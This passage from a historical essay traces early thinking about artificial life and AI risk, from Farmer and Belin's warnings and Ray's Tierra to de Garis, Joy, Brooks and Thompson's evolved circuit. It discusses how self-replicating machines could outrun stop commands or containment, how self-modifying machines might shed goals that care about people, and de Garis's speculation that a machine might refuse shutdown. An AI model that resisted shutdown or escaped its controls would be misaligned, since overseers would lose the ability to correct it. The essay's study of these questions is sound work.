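They based the date mostly on hardware. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years. They took the brain to have 10¹⁰ neurons handling 100 bits a second each, or 10¹² bits a second in all, and expected computers to match it by about 2025. An estimate off by a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only twenty years, so they didn't need to know much about the brain. They admitted that software, which has no such growth curve, was the harder part. They wanted programs that learn, write other programs and pursue goals in situations nobody has specified, and they weren't sure whether this would take a few breakthroughs or many small steps. Their forecast was for 2040 to 2090, so it can't be checked yet.

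They did not require a sharp line between living and non-living things. They listed eight properties of life, including self-reproduction, a stored self-description and the ability to evolve, and found that computer viruses already had most of them. The viruses of 1990 fell short mainly because small random changes nearly always broke them and they needed human programmers to evolve.

Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve far faster than natural ones, because organisms that understand their own design can change it on purpose. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that a giraffe that stretches its neck will have longer-necked offspring. Giraffes don't inherit stretched necks, but a giraffe that could edit genes could give its offspring longer necks if it decided they would be useful. Farmer and Belin thought people would first edit the machines for commercial reasons,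 as they already revise car blueprints, and that the machines would take over the editing as they became more intelligent.

This would be quicker because an editor can rule out many bad changes without testing them. If, to use made-up numbers, one random change in a thousand improves a design, blind evolution has to test about a thousand variants for each improvement. An editor who can rule out 99 per cent of the bad changes in advance has to test about ten. Good's intelligence explosion also has machines improving machines, but he imagined a single line of ever cleverer designers, whereas Farmer and Belin imagined a population in which edits spread if they lead to more copies.

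Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would come whether or not anyone studied it, because it would be profitable. Their peaceful example was a NASA design for a factory on the Moon. The design came from a summer study whose results Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. According to Farmer and Belin, 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start machines that mined aluminium, built more of themselves and launched the surplus into orbit for a space station.

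NASA's abstract of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as remotely controlled and reprogrammable. The team's *Conclusions and Recommendations* proposed to start with a robot that assembled another robot from parts that people supplied. People could then stop the process either by sending a command or by withholding the parts. Withholding parts would stop working as the project succeeded, because the factory would eventually make all its own. A command would stop the process only if every copy had a working receiver. If one factory became two after a year and the number kept doubling annually, there would be 1,024 after ten years. A stop command that worked on 99.9 per cent of them would leave one running on average, and ten years later there would be about a thousand again, possibly all with the same broken receiver.

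Farmer and Belin's worst case was the military use of self-reproducing machines. They thought battlefield robots and satellite weapons that could reproduce would be extremely useful to an army. They noted that governments had found it very hard to agree to dismantle nuclear weapons, which stay where people put them. An agreement to dismantle self-reproducing weapons might achieve nothing, because the machines could by then be "literally out of our control". A long war between artificial armies would destroy the countries that fought it and leave behind organisms even more hostile than their makers. The only remedy they offered was a treaty banning such weapons before anyone built them.

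They took their picture of how this might happen from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a planet is surrounded by a ring of hostile self-reproducing satellites that began as a missile shield. Each side learned to jam the other's signals, so each gave its satellites more autonomy. The story contains a good argument that military designers have reasons to make a stop command hard to use, or to leave it out, because the enemy may learn to send it. The NASA engineers had no such reason. This part of the paper has held up better than the hardware estimate, and it does not depend on machines being cleverer than people or having goals in any strong sense.

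### Their welcome for successors

Near the end of the paper, Farmer and Belin considered how people should feel about being replaced, and declined to call it simply bad. They argued that no species has lasted forever and that there is no reason to think humans are exempt, but that people might be the first species to create their own successor. The successors could be "cold and malevolent" if the work went badly, or glorious and far wiser than people if it went well. Farmer and Belin compared humanity's position in the good case to that of the parents in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, who are proud but bereft when their children develop powers the parents can't share. They thought that rejecting artificial life without thinking harder about it would be "a shallow anthropocentrism".

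A reader can accept the warning, which is a set of predictions about markets, armies and things that copy themselves, and still reject the welcome, which is a judgement about what matters. The argument for that judgement is thin. Species have always died out, but that doesn't make it acceptable to hurry the process along, any more than the certainty of death makes killing acceptable. Their calm is easier to understand given that they defined artificial life broadly enough to include genetically engineered people, since altered human descendants are much less alarming to imagine than self-reproducing tanks.

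Farmer and Belin also hoped that very high intelligence might bring enlightened behaviour that lesser creatures can't conceive of. Under the orthogonality thesis, nobody can count on this. They partly conceded the point themselves, writing on the same page that the forces that create artificial organisms will shape them, so war machines would turn out differently from productive ones.

Farmer and Belin's own account of evolution raises another difficulty for this hope. They said that people would shape the organisms' innate drives "at the outset, at least", but organisms that edit their own designs can edit those drives. According to the superintelligence argument, a capable agent would protect the goal it started with. Selection in a population doesn't guarantee this, because a lineage that drops its concern for humans and puts the effort into reproduction will tend to outgrow one that keeps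 it. If Farmer and Belin were right about how these organisms would evolve, good drives at the start would not be enough.

They described the paper as deliberately provocative and said they might be wrong about the future. Others revived the successor argument in the 2026 dispute over AI that evolves.

### Parasites in Tierra

When Farmer and Belin wrote, the self-copying programs they knew of had not evolved beyond a fairly simple level. Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had worked in the rainforests of Costa Rica, was then getting much further with his program Tierra, as Levy (1992) recounts in *Artificial life*. Ray wanted natural selection to happen inside a computer. In other programs of the time, such as Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a person chose which offspring would breed. Ray thought this could never be as creative as letting the creatures compete.

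Tierra's creatures were short programs in a shared block of memory. Ray wrote only one, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long. It reproduced in four steps:

1. It measured its own length.
2. It reserved a block of free memory of that size.
3. It copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. The copy received its own share of processor time, and both programs started again.

A separate routine, the reaper, began to delete creatures when the memory was 80 per cent full. It mostly deleted the oldest, but creatures that made many errors moved up its list. Ray also added mutation. According to Hayles, a copying error occurred about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's offspring would have contained one. *Digital Darwinism*, an article in the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger (1992), gives the size of the memory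 as 60,000 instructions, enough for about 600 copies of the ancestor before the reaper began deleting. One replication took a little over 800 steps and Ray's laptop ran twelve million steps an hour, so it could produce nearly 15,000 offspring an hour.

Ray first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990. A creature of 79 instructions appeared and overtook the ancestor, since a shorter program takes less time to copy, and still shorter ones followed. Then a creature of 45 instructions began to spread. Ray thought a program needed at least sixty or so instructions to copy itself. This creature could not copy itself and was using other creatures' code to reproduce.

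It could do this because Tierra's programs located code by pattern. An ordinary program jumps to a numbered place in memory. A Tierran program gave a short pattern, such as 1001, and the system searched nearby memory for the opposite pattern, 0110. Ray chose this method because it still worked after many mutations. But the search could continue past the end of the program's own code, and Ray had prevented programs from overwriting each other's code but not from running it. A program that had lost its copying section would therefore find a neighbour's and run that.

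The parasites did well until they crowded out the hosts they needed, and then their numbers crashed. Some hosts evolved to stop leaving a record of their position and size where parasites could read it, though this meant they had to measure themselves again each time they copied themselves. These hosts nearly wiped out the 45-instruction parasites, but then new parasites appeared that could also measure themselves. In later runs, hyperparasites evolved. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying code, that code redirected the parasite's processor time to copying the hyperparasite.

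Other runs followed the same broad pattern, and parasites usually appeared within a few million steps. Levy describes Ray as astonished. Langton, Farmer and their colleagues, who knew most about such systems in 1990, had warned him not to expect much. They thought mutations would break his programs and that real evolution would take years of work. They were far too pessimistic, as the first arms race took about ten minutes in a program small enough to run on a laptop.

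Tierra is not an example of a machine that resists control, because its creatures had no goals and could not represent Ray or the reaper. But they evolved uses for the shared memory that Ray had not thought of. Engineers who used an explicit score to guide evolution had the same problem, with more practical consequences.

### A computer inside the computer

Taylor and Dorin report that in 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal expected people to let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments. Ray's alarming first plan for such an experiment was to let programs in real machine code evolve in the memory of an isolated personal computer, with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port and a label saying "containment facility". The bars would not have stopped a careless or malicious person with a copy of the program from spreading it. A year earlier, in November 1988, a student's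 self-copying program had spread across the internet and brought many computers to a halt. That worm could not evolve, but Ray's creatures could, and Levy points out that selection would have favoured whichever were hardest to eradicate, as DDT favours resistant insects.

When Ray visited Los Alamos in late 1989, Langton and Farmer suggested that he use an imaginary computer instead. He would invent a machine with its own instructions, simulate it on a real one, and let the creatures live in the simulation. No real processor can execute those instructions, so a creature copied onto another computer would be just a string of numbers. Ray (1995) wrote in *Containment* that it would be no more likely to run than the figures in a spreadsheet are to start copying themselves.

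This is a better barrier than metal bars because it travels with the creature. But anyone can install the simulator on another machine, and the simulator is an ordinary program that may have flaws.

Farmer and Belin wrote that "all responsible researchers in artificial life" followed a containment protocol of this kind. They were describing VENUS, an earlier program by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, in which mutating programs competed for memory in a specialised environment with no access to the operating system. Their claim is hard to test as a description of the field, because anyone who ignored the protocol would presumably not count as responsible. Only a few months earlier, Ray had been planning to work without such a protocol, and he changed his plan because he happened to ask the right people. The episode does show that an informal norm existed and that senior members of the field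 passed it on, although no rule or review board enforced it.

The computer security researcher Eugene Spafford, who had analysed the 1988 worm, objected to the way artificial life researchers talked about viruses. Using Farmer and Belin's list of the properties of life, he concluded that computer viruses are close to being alive but not quite, partly because they depend so heavily on the computer and its users. He also didn't think that interest in them as life excused releasing them. Some of the viruses then damaging people's computers had begun as supposedly harmless experiments, and nobody had been able to recall them. Spafford thought artificial life researchers should learn from this that things that are almost alive can already be hazardous, and that careless work with organic forms could have much worse results.

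### A reserve across the internet

In 1994 Ray proposed connecting Tierra to the internet. He thought evolution needed a bigger and more varied world, and hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Volunteers would run the program in the background on thousands of computers. It would be busiest at night, when people weren't using their machines, so activity would follow the darkness around the globe. Hayles notes that Ray presented the plan alongside another for saving rainforest in Costa Rica. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes the Tierra plan in full.

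Ray kept the virtual computer and added a virtual network. His *Network Tierra FAQ* explained that the Tierra software did not evolve or spread by itself, and that a person had to install it on each machine. If a creature tried to move to a network address, the software replaced it with the closest address that belonged to a participating machine. Creatures could not access the disk or memory outside their own block. Ray also promised hard limits on how much network traffic each creature could generate. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, known for helping catch the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project's security.

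Ray compared the system to email. The humans who write emails are beyond control and sometimes malicious, he said, but their messages do no harm because they are only data as they cross the network. The comparison is less reassuring than he meant it to be, because the harmlessness of data depends on the software that handles it. The 1988 worm had spread partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program, which could be made to treat part of a message as a command.

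Tierra was small and gave its creatures very few ways to affect anything, so an accidental escape was unlikely. The creatures would also have had to find the flaw by chance, since selection doesn't favour partial steps toward escape that bring no benefit. But creatures in a reserve on thousands of machines would make a great many attempts, and one that did get out would leave descendants that could do the same.

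Ray also suggested charging creatures for using the network so that they would evolve to use it less. This might have worked, but they might also have evolved to pass the charge on to other creatures, just as the hyperparasites had used other creatures' processor time. A fixed limit in software that does not evolve is much safer than an incentive, at least in a system already known to produce cheats.

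The reserve would have been easy to stop in one way, because each volunteer could turn off the program at any time. Ray called this a "local catastrophe" for the creatures. However, in the proposal's section on *Commitment*, he asks volunteers to stay for the long term and says that the reserve should become a permanent part of the network if complex software begins to evolve, which is also when the risk would have been highest. Anyone who wanted to use the evolved software would have had to translate it into a form that real computers could run, deliberately removing the main barrier.

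The explosion Ray hoped for never came. His precautions therefore never had to hold the kind of complex organism that he designed them for.

### Why they spoke as creators

In his essay *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, Ray described organisms like his as "independent instances of life" rather than models of it. He was willing to count anything as living if it copied itself and could evolve without limit. Langton held more generally that life is a property of a system's organisation, not its material.

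Hayles wanted to know how intelligent people could believe this of computer code. Part of her answer is philosophical. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who spent several months at the Santa Fe Institute, found that many researchers there used the word "world" for any closed system in which simple laws produce complicated results. Some thought the physical universe was itself made of information. On that view, a creature in Tierra is the same kind of thing as a beetle, though the details differ.

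Hayles also gives a professional reason for calling the creatures alive. Other scientists kept asking what artificial life was good for. If Tierra is a simulation, biologists may learn nothing about real parasites from it, but if its creatures are alive, they are worth studying for their own sake. Storytelling also made the creatures seem alive. People described the growing and shrinking bars on Ray's screen as a drama of races and invaders. In a promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute, lightning flickers over a landscape, antlike creatures multiply, and a death's head arrives to thin them out. Hayles finds echoes of Genesis in this. Helmreich made the religious theme central to *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), which connects the researchers' talk of making worlds with biblical creation and with stories of fathers and frontiers.

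Thinking of programs as offspring explains some of the artificial life researchers' attitude to risk. A reporter once asked Langton how he would feel about his children living among a lot of artificial life. He asked whether the reporter meant his biological children or the children of his mind, borrowing Moravec's phrase. People who see their programs this way will not see succession simply as a loss, since parents expect their children to outlive them. Seeing programs as offspring would also explain Langton's unease about shutting them down.

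Talking like a creator explains much less about who took precautions. Farmer and Belin were among those who talked most like creators, expecting organisms that were alive "under any reasonable definition", yet they gave the darkest warning in the field. Farmer and Langton also talked Ray out of using real machine code. In his argument for the reserve, Ray called his creatures both wild organisms and harmless data. The two descriptions were consistent because the creatures were active inside the virtual computer and inert outside it.

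The precautions probably owed more to the 1988 worm and to the fact that running the creatures on a virtual computer took almost no extra work. Ray needed one anyway, because real machine code is too brittle to survive much mutation, and it also kept the creatures contained. In the internet reserve, however, the larger and more connected world that he wanted for evolution made the creatures harder to isolate. He chose to connect them and rely on software to contain them.

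## 1989 to 2002: warnings from inside and the replies to them

Ray relied on a virtual computer, which did not itself evolve, to contain his evolving programs. Hugo de Garis, who evolved artificial neural networks, expected future machines to redesign themselves and doubted that any rule their makers gave them would survive the redesign. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) called for a world conference on the question, and *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) put the argument to philosophers.

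In the 1990s, at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, de Garis set out to build an early version of what he had warned about. He had already evolved a neural network that made a pair of stick legs walk, and he reasoned that if he could evolve one behaviour he could evolve many. In his CAM-Brain project he planned to evolve small neural circuits separately and join them by hand into an artificial brain. According to the Fandom fan wiki page *Hugo de Garis*, the full brain would have had a billion neurons, in about ten million circuits of roughly a hundred neurons each. De Garis thought earlier neural models had failed to behave intelligently because they were too small. Igor Aleksander, a British neural-network engineer, replied that size was not what made the problem puzzling. De Garis never got a billion-neuron brain to work.

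### A brain that nobody could check

His argument of 1990 runs roughly as follows:

1. Within one or two generations, engineers will be able to build machines with as many artificial neurons as a brain.
2. The most intelligent of these machines, which he called artilects (short for artificial intellects), will experiment on their own structure and keep the changes that work.
3. People cannot work out what such a change will do, because that would take more intelligence than they have.
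4. A change could remove whatever makes the machine care about people, even if its builders gave it a moral code at the start.
5. So people can never be sure that artilects will stay friendly, and cannot rule out a conflict with them.

The sound part of this applies to much simpler machines. Evolution keeps a circuit because it scored well on the cases tested, which are usually a tiny share of those it could meet. A circuit with 100 on-off inputs can receive 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and testing a billion of them a second would take around 40 trillion years. The designer of an ordinary circuit can argue from what each part is for, but nobody chose an evolved circuit's parts for a purpose. An engineer could still provide a guarantee separately, by analysing the finished circuit or putting a simple limiter between it and the motors. In CAM-Brain this would have been very hard, because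 testing ten million circuits one at a time shows little about how they behave together.

However, being unable to guarantee how a machine will behave is not evidence that it will be hostile, let alone take over, any more than it is with a guard dog. De Garis mostly respected this difference in 1990, when he wrote only that hostilities "cannot be excluded". But he also wrote that an artilect is beyond human control by definition, and he accepted that people would build other intelligent machines that stayed totally obedient. He therefore had to explain why anyone would build the uncontrollable kind, and his explanation was military competition, since each side would fear that the other was building smarter robot soldiers. This is a better argument than the definition, and Farmer and Belin made much the same point in 1990.

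The second premise also has a problem. A machine that understood its design well enough to foresee the effect of a change would not need random experiments, and according to the superintelligence argument it would reject any change to its goal. A machine that couldn't foresee the effect would be in the same position as the people in premise 3 and have the same reason to be wary. De Garis saw part of this problem when he pointed out that the top level of any mind has nothing above it to judge whether a change is an improvement. He suspected that artilects might have to fall back on survival as their standard, as living things do. He also wondered whether a modified copy would agree to be switched off if its makers thought the experiment had failed.

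Several people suggested to de Garis that he make it impossible for artilects to harm humans, as Asimov had done with the robots in his stories. One correspondent, whose letter he printed in *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, thought such machines would need a kind of BIOS, the basic software between a computer's hardware and its other programs. De Garis had already answered in 1990 that Asimov's laws don't suit machines that change themselves at random. He is right if those changes can alter the laws. A rule in separate hardware that the machine can't alter is safer, at least until the machine can build a successor that lacks the rule.

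De Garis most expected a conflict between people. In *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, "Cosmists" want to build artilects as the next stage of evolution and "Terrans" want to stop them. The Terrans argue that the risk is zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect. He expected the resulting war to kill billions. He was divided himself, feeling religious awe at the thought of building something godlike and terror at what might follow. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, calls him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" because he was building brains while warning that doing so might destroy the world.

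De Garis's numbers are the least convincing part of his argument. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), he claimed that machine intelligence was evolving a million times faster than human intelligence, because chip performance doubled every year or so and human brains had taken a million years to double their capacities. But doubling a chip's performance does not double its intelligence. He made the same jump in the book, where he expected memory chips to store one bit on a single atom by 2020 and concluded that machines could become trillions of trillions of times smarter than people. When colleagues objected that capacity isn't intelligence, he answered that evolution had already built a conscious brain out of molecules, so science would eventually learn how, which supports the possibility of artilects but not his figures.

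Other roboticists were scathing. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes Chris Malcolm, who worked on robots at Edinburgh, as calling the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had caught the attention of the popular media. It also quotes Kevin Warwick as calling it a "hellish nightmare", although Warwick's own forecast was almost as bleak.

### Warwick's shorter argument

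Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, built small wheeled robots that sensed obstacles with ultrasound and learned by trial and error to avoid them. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he predicted that machines would come to dominate people. He argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent creatures on it, and that machines may become more intelligent than humans fairly soon.

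Warwick's robots supported only the modest claim that a machine that learns can end up with behaviour its builder didn't write. They couldn't show that learning to avoid walls would lead to human-level intelligence, and nothing they did required power over anyone. The first premise also leaves out that humans came to dominate other animals through hands, numbers and cooperation as well as intelligence, that they wanted the land and the meat, and that the most intelligent people rarely rule other humans.

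Proponents of the superintelligence argument try to fill this gap with instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine would have reasons to seek resources whatever its goal. Without such an idea, Warwick's conclusion is only about what machines would be able to do. He also treats machines as a single party, like a species, although they would belong to different owners and might work against each other.

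Warwick did propose a way to avoid the outcome he forecast. Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Warwick expected all humans to become cyborgs by adding computers to their brains. Brooks proposed something similar in 2002, in the fullest answer that another builder of reactive robots gave to forecasts like Warwick's.

### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had learned from people who built robots or artificial life, though he built neither himself. Brosl Hasslacher, Tilden's collaborator, had helped introduce Joy to chaos theory in the early 1980s. In the summer of 1999 Hasslacher told him that circuits made from individual molecules were now practical. Joy had thought nanotechnology would not work any time soon, and this changed his mind. He published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) in the April 2000 issue of Wired.

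Joy worried most about technologies that could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where programs that copy themselves out of control can at worst bring down machines or a network. Robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines would copy themselves in the physical world. Making them would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, so a small group could cause the kind of damage that had once required a state. Joy thought that defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. Drexler had proposed using tiny machines as an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that this system might attack the biosphere itself.

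He concluded that people should give up research that is too dangerous, and he called this relinquishment. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He also wanted inspections, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

This argument does not require a machine with goals, and it is strong where copying takes few resources. A virus needs only a host, but a robot that copies itself needs metal, chips and motors, and even NASA's lunar factory would have started with 100 tonnes of equipment. Joy nevertheless called it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot, which he thought possible by 2030, to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. Drexler had shown why that step might be large, at least for machines that nobody designed to evolve. Joy's long struggle to make software reliable was a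 good reason to expect accidents, but also a reason to doubt that intelligent robots would arrive by 2030.

The essay also describes another way people could lose control, without machines seizing it. Joy found the scenario in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski imagined people handing over one decision after another because machines decided better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". The scenario is close to Butler's letter of 1863, and Joy admitted with some discomfort that he saw merit in it.

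### Stanford, 1 April 2000

Joy defended his position at a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an audience member's report, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter had deliberately invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, so the speakers argued about how soon machines might match people and whether anyone should try to stop them.

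The two pioneers of evolutionary computation were the sceptics about timing. John Holland (not the Holland who studied Walter's tortoises) had invented genetic algorithms, a family of evolutionary algorithms that splice candidate solutions together. By another listener's account, he said that people understood intelligence only slightly and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without success. Energy Daily quotes him making the same case elsewhere. He said "Sentient computers are possible", but did not expect them before there was a mature theory, which would typically take decades.

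Holland had good reason to doubt that evolution could work without theory. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, written for a meeting in Holland's honour, conceded that genetic algorithms had played only a modest role as design tools in science and engineering. But if Holland meant that capable AI would have to wait for theory, he was wrong, because engineers have since built very capable systems by training large neural networks without a mature theory of intelligence. The lack of theory does make it hard for builders to predict what their systems will do, which was de Garis's complaint.

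John Koza had invented genetic programming, a method of evolving computer programs. He told the audience that he had repeatedly tried to evolve programs that modelled a tiny piece of human perception or thought, equivalent to perhaps a second of brain activity, and that each took about 10¹⁵ operations. A computer performing 100 million operations a second would need almost four months for that. Koza took the number as a sign of how far away machine intelligence was.

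Billy Brown answered this three days later in a mailing-list message, which Bradbury (2000) quotes in *RE: Hofstadter Symposium*. Brown pointed out that engineers were already building a machine that could do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and he expected AI researchers to be able to afford that much computing power in about a decade. Another answer is that searching for a program takes much more computation than running the one it finds. If a search tries a million programs and each trial takes a billion operations, the search takes 10¹⁵ operations, but the winning program needs only a billion each time it runs, and anyone can copy it. Kurzweil made a similar point about his speech-recognition software.

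Koza reportedly gave some support to Joy's case for stopping, though he thought intelligent machines were a long way off. The two positions are consistent because Joy's main examples, such as engineered diseases, did not depend on such machines.

In a talk transcribed on organism.earth as *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec opposed Joy and put the possibility of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero", because a company that makes even one process slightly better grows at its competitors' expense. He expected defences to develop as immune systems had. If someone made a disease, a thousand times as many people would work on a cure. This is reassuring only if the disease spreads slowly enough for them to finish, and Moravec granted that there might be considerable damage first.

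Moravec also explained how his robots would learn to behave. He expected a series of household robots, starting with a vacuum cleaner that mapped the house, to reach human-like reasoning in thirty or forty years. After the first generation, built-in modules would detect good and bad outcomes and adjust the robot's habits. Owners could add signals by telling it not to do something. Before acting, later models would predict how people would feel. This is a sensible way to train a helpful machine, but it teaches the machine to avoid disapproval, which is the same as avoiding harm only when people notice the harm and object. It therefore does not solve Wiener's problem.

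Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, directly answered Joy's fear of runaway copying. He described a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines don't carry a full set of instructions and must receive them from outside. NASA's stop command had to reach every machine to work, whereas these machines would stop if they received nothing. However, an attacker who can imitate the transmitter can send the machines new instructions, and the design protects nobody from a builder who decides not to use it.

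Kevin Kelly had described lifelike machines as out of human control, but he answered Hofstadter's question with a firm no. He thought intelligent machines would fill many specialised niches, as the pocket calculator had, and that none would replace people altogether. This is a useful objection to Warwick, who ranked humans and machines on a single scale, but it is weak if machines eventually outperform people in every niche.

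The audience mostly sided against Joy. The Integrity Papers describe Kurzweil drawing general laughter by reading a mock press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead with everything, without restraint, was probably naive. Afterwards, people crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour. Geraci cites a less sympathetic response, the 5 April Wired headline "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'".

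### Brooks on takeover and merging

Brooks agreed with the forecasters about what is possible. In *Flesh and Machines* (Brooks, 2002), he argued that people are machines made of biological molecules and differ from his walking robot Genghis in quantity rather than quality. He compared resistance to this idea with resistance to Copernicus and Darwin, who had also made humans seem less special. He reasoned that if people are machines and have emotions, then some machines have emotions, and he saw no reason in principle why machines made of steel and silicon could not have them too.

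Brooks was much less impressed by the methods then available. He wrote that artificial evolution had hit a "glass ceiling". Ray's first results with Tierra had caused great excitement at a conference, but years of further work, including runs on thousands of networked computers, had produced nothing much more interesting. Karl Sims had evolved simulated creatures that swam, crawled and competed for a block, and nobody had significantly improved on them in over five years. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had gone on to manufacture evolved creatures in plastic, but Brooks saw no new idea in their work that would let evolution keep improving them. Evolution had stalled in all these experiments, while de Garis's argument depended on it speeding up by itself.

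Brooks considered four explanations: badly chosen parameters, environments that were too simple, too little computing power, and something missing from the models of biology. He bet on the last and called it "the juice", by which he meant a piece of mathematics rather than a new force. A simulation of falling objects that left out mass would get the falling right, because gravity accelerates light and heavy things equally, but it would never get collisions right, however long the programmer adjusted the settings. Brooks thought that models of life and intelligence might lack something just as basic.

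In *Flesh, robots and God*, a Salon interview about the book, he said people would not suddenly build a robot smart enough to take over the world. They would build robots one after another over the next 20 to 40 years, deciding along the way which features they liked, and "when we don't like uppity robots" they would put controls in. He compared a lone genius building a monster to somebody building a 747 in the backyard. Asked whether robots could want to survive and be able to reproduce, he said nobody knew how to build such machines, but he didn't see why it shouldn't be possible.

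Brooks had built his own robots this way since 1985. His argument is a good reply to anyone who imagines a finished superintelligence appearing in a laboratory without warning. As a general reply, it also has to assume that people will notice a bad feature while they can still remove it, and that they will be willing to. Moravec expected the same gradual sequence of household products and still concluded that robots would replace people. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described is gradual as well. The comparison with a 747 is also weaker for software, because copying a program costs almost nothing, while a second aeroplane costs nearly as much as the first.

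The interview and the book are also in some tension. Brooks hoped that the juice, once found, might "enable rapid progress in AI and Alife". If one missing idea is holding back progress, its discovery could bring a jump in ability and leave much less time to add controls step by step. Brooks didn't know what the idea was, so he could hardly say how big the jump would be.

His other answer was that people and robots would converge. Tens of thousands of people already had cochlear implants wired to their nerves, and he expected implants to spread until humans drifted "in the robotic direction" while robots grew more intelligent. That would make the two sides in Warwick's story harder to tell apart. But robots could still pull ahead, because an engineer can replace a robot's whole computer, while a person with an implant keeps their old brain. Joy also doubted that the result of such a merger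 would still be human, though he had in mind the more extreme case of people moving their minds into machines.

In the chapters on emotion and consciousness, Brooks worried more about what people might do to robots. Nobody feels guilty about a refrigerator that works day and night, and he thought most robots could be equally unfeeling servants. But if people gave robots emotions and came to empathise with them, they would be responsible for the robots' welfare, "sort of like children". That would complicate his plan for uppity robots, because installing controls in a machine with feelings and rights would not be a purely technical decision.

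Kurzweil replied to Brooks in Wired's *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002). Both expected computers to match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. Brooks had complained that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software, and Kurzweil answered that researchers would work out how the brain is organised and copy its principles. He thought they already knew some of what Brooks called "the juice", such as self-organisation and massive parallelism. Brooks had also accused him of neglecting hormones and the body, and Kurzweil replied that hormones carry little information and are easier to model than neurons, and that a machine could have a robot body or a virtual one.

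He did not discuss how to control such a machine, though his proposal bears on the question. A machine copied from the brain might inherit some human concerns, which would make it less alien than de Garis's artilect. But people have never been able to guarantee each other's behaviour, and it would be no easier to guarantee the behaviour of a copy that its makers only partly understood.

### Why the forecasts sounded like religion

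Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offers a reason why so many engineers kept their distance from these books. He calls the outlook of Moravec, Kurzweil and their allies "Apocalyptic AI", and counts de Garis and Warwick among its supporters. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, the faithful suffer in a corrupt world until God replaces it and gives them new, glorified bodies. Geraci argues that in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people suffer from slow, forgetful, mortal brains until technology gives them new bodies and then a life in software, and even brings back the dead as simulations. In his reading, evolution replaces God as what makes the outcome certain.

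The pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil well. It fits Warwick less well because he wanted to keep the body, and de Garis less well because he predicted a war rather than a rescue, although de Garis did write of building gods. Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, made a similar comparison in 2009, which *just an artifact* quotes. He said that technologists were offering "almost religious visions" that resonated with the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven.

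Working roboticists also paid little attention to the forecasts. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Believing in mind uploading doesn't help with practical work such as building a firefighting robot. Hobbyists were more curious, and 30 per cent of those who answered his survey had read at least one of the books. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, ran a special report on the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Most contributors, including Brooks, were sceptical. They mostly accepted that a computer could equal the brain in principle but thought it would take centuries, which already looks far too long.

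A forecast's resemblance to an old religious hope does not make it false, and Geraci does not claim that it does. The resemblance is a reason to examine closely any step that makes the outcome inevitable, such as de Garis's jump from memory chips to godlike minds. It does not affect de Garis's point that an evolved circuit comes without a guarantee, which engineers could check by evolving one.

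## 1991 to 2020: evolved systems that passed the test and missed the intent

Adrian Thompson, a member of the Sussex group, evolved an electronic circuit in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal wiring a computer can change, so he could test every candidate circuit on real silicon. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and a candidate scored well if its average output voltage differed sharply between the two. Thompson let the algorithm use 100 of the chip's cells and gave the circuit no clock, although one cycle of the slower tone lasts around a hundred thousand times longer than a cell takes to react.

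After 5,000 generations, a circuit separated the tones perfectly. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), Thompson found that it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled the cells that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit got worse. Those cells were apparently influencing the others through electromagnetic coupling, which human designers normally try to prevent.

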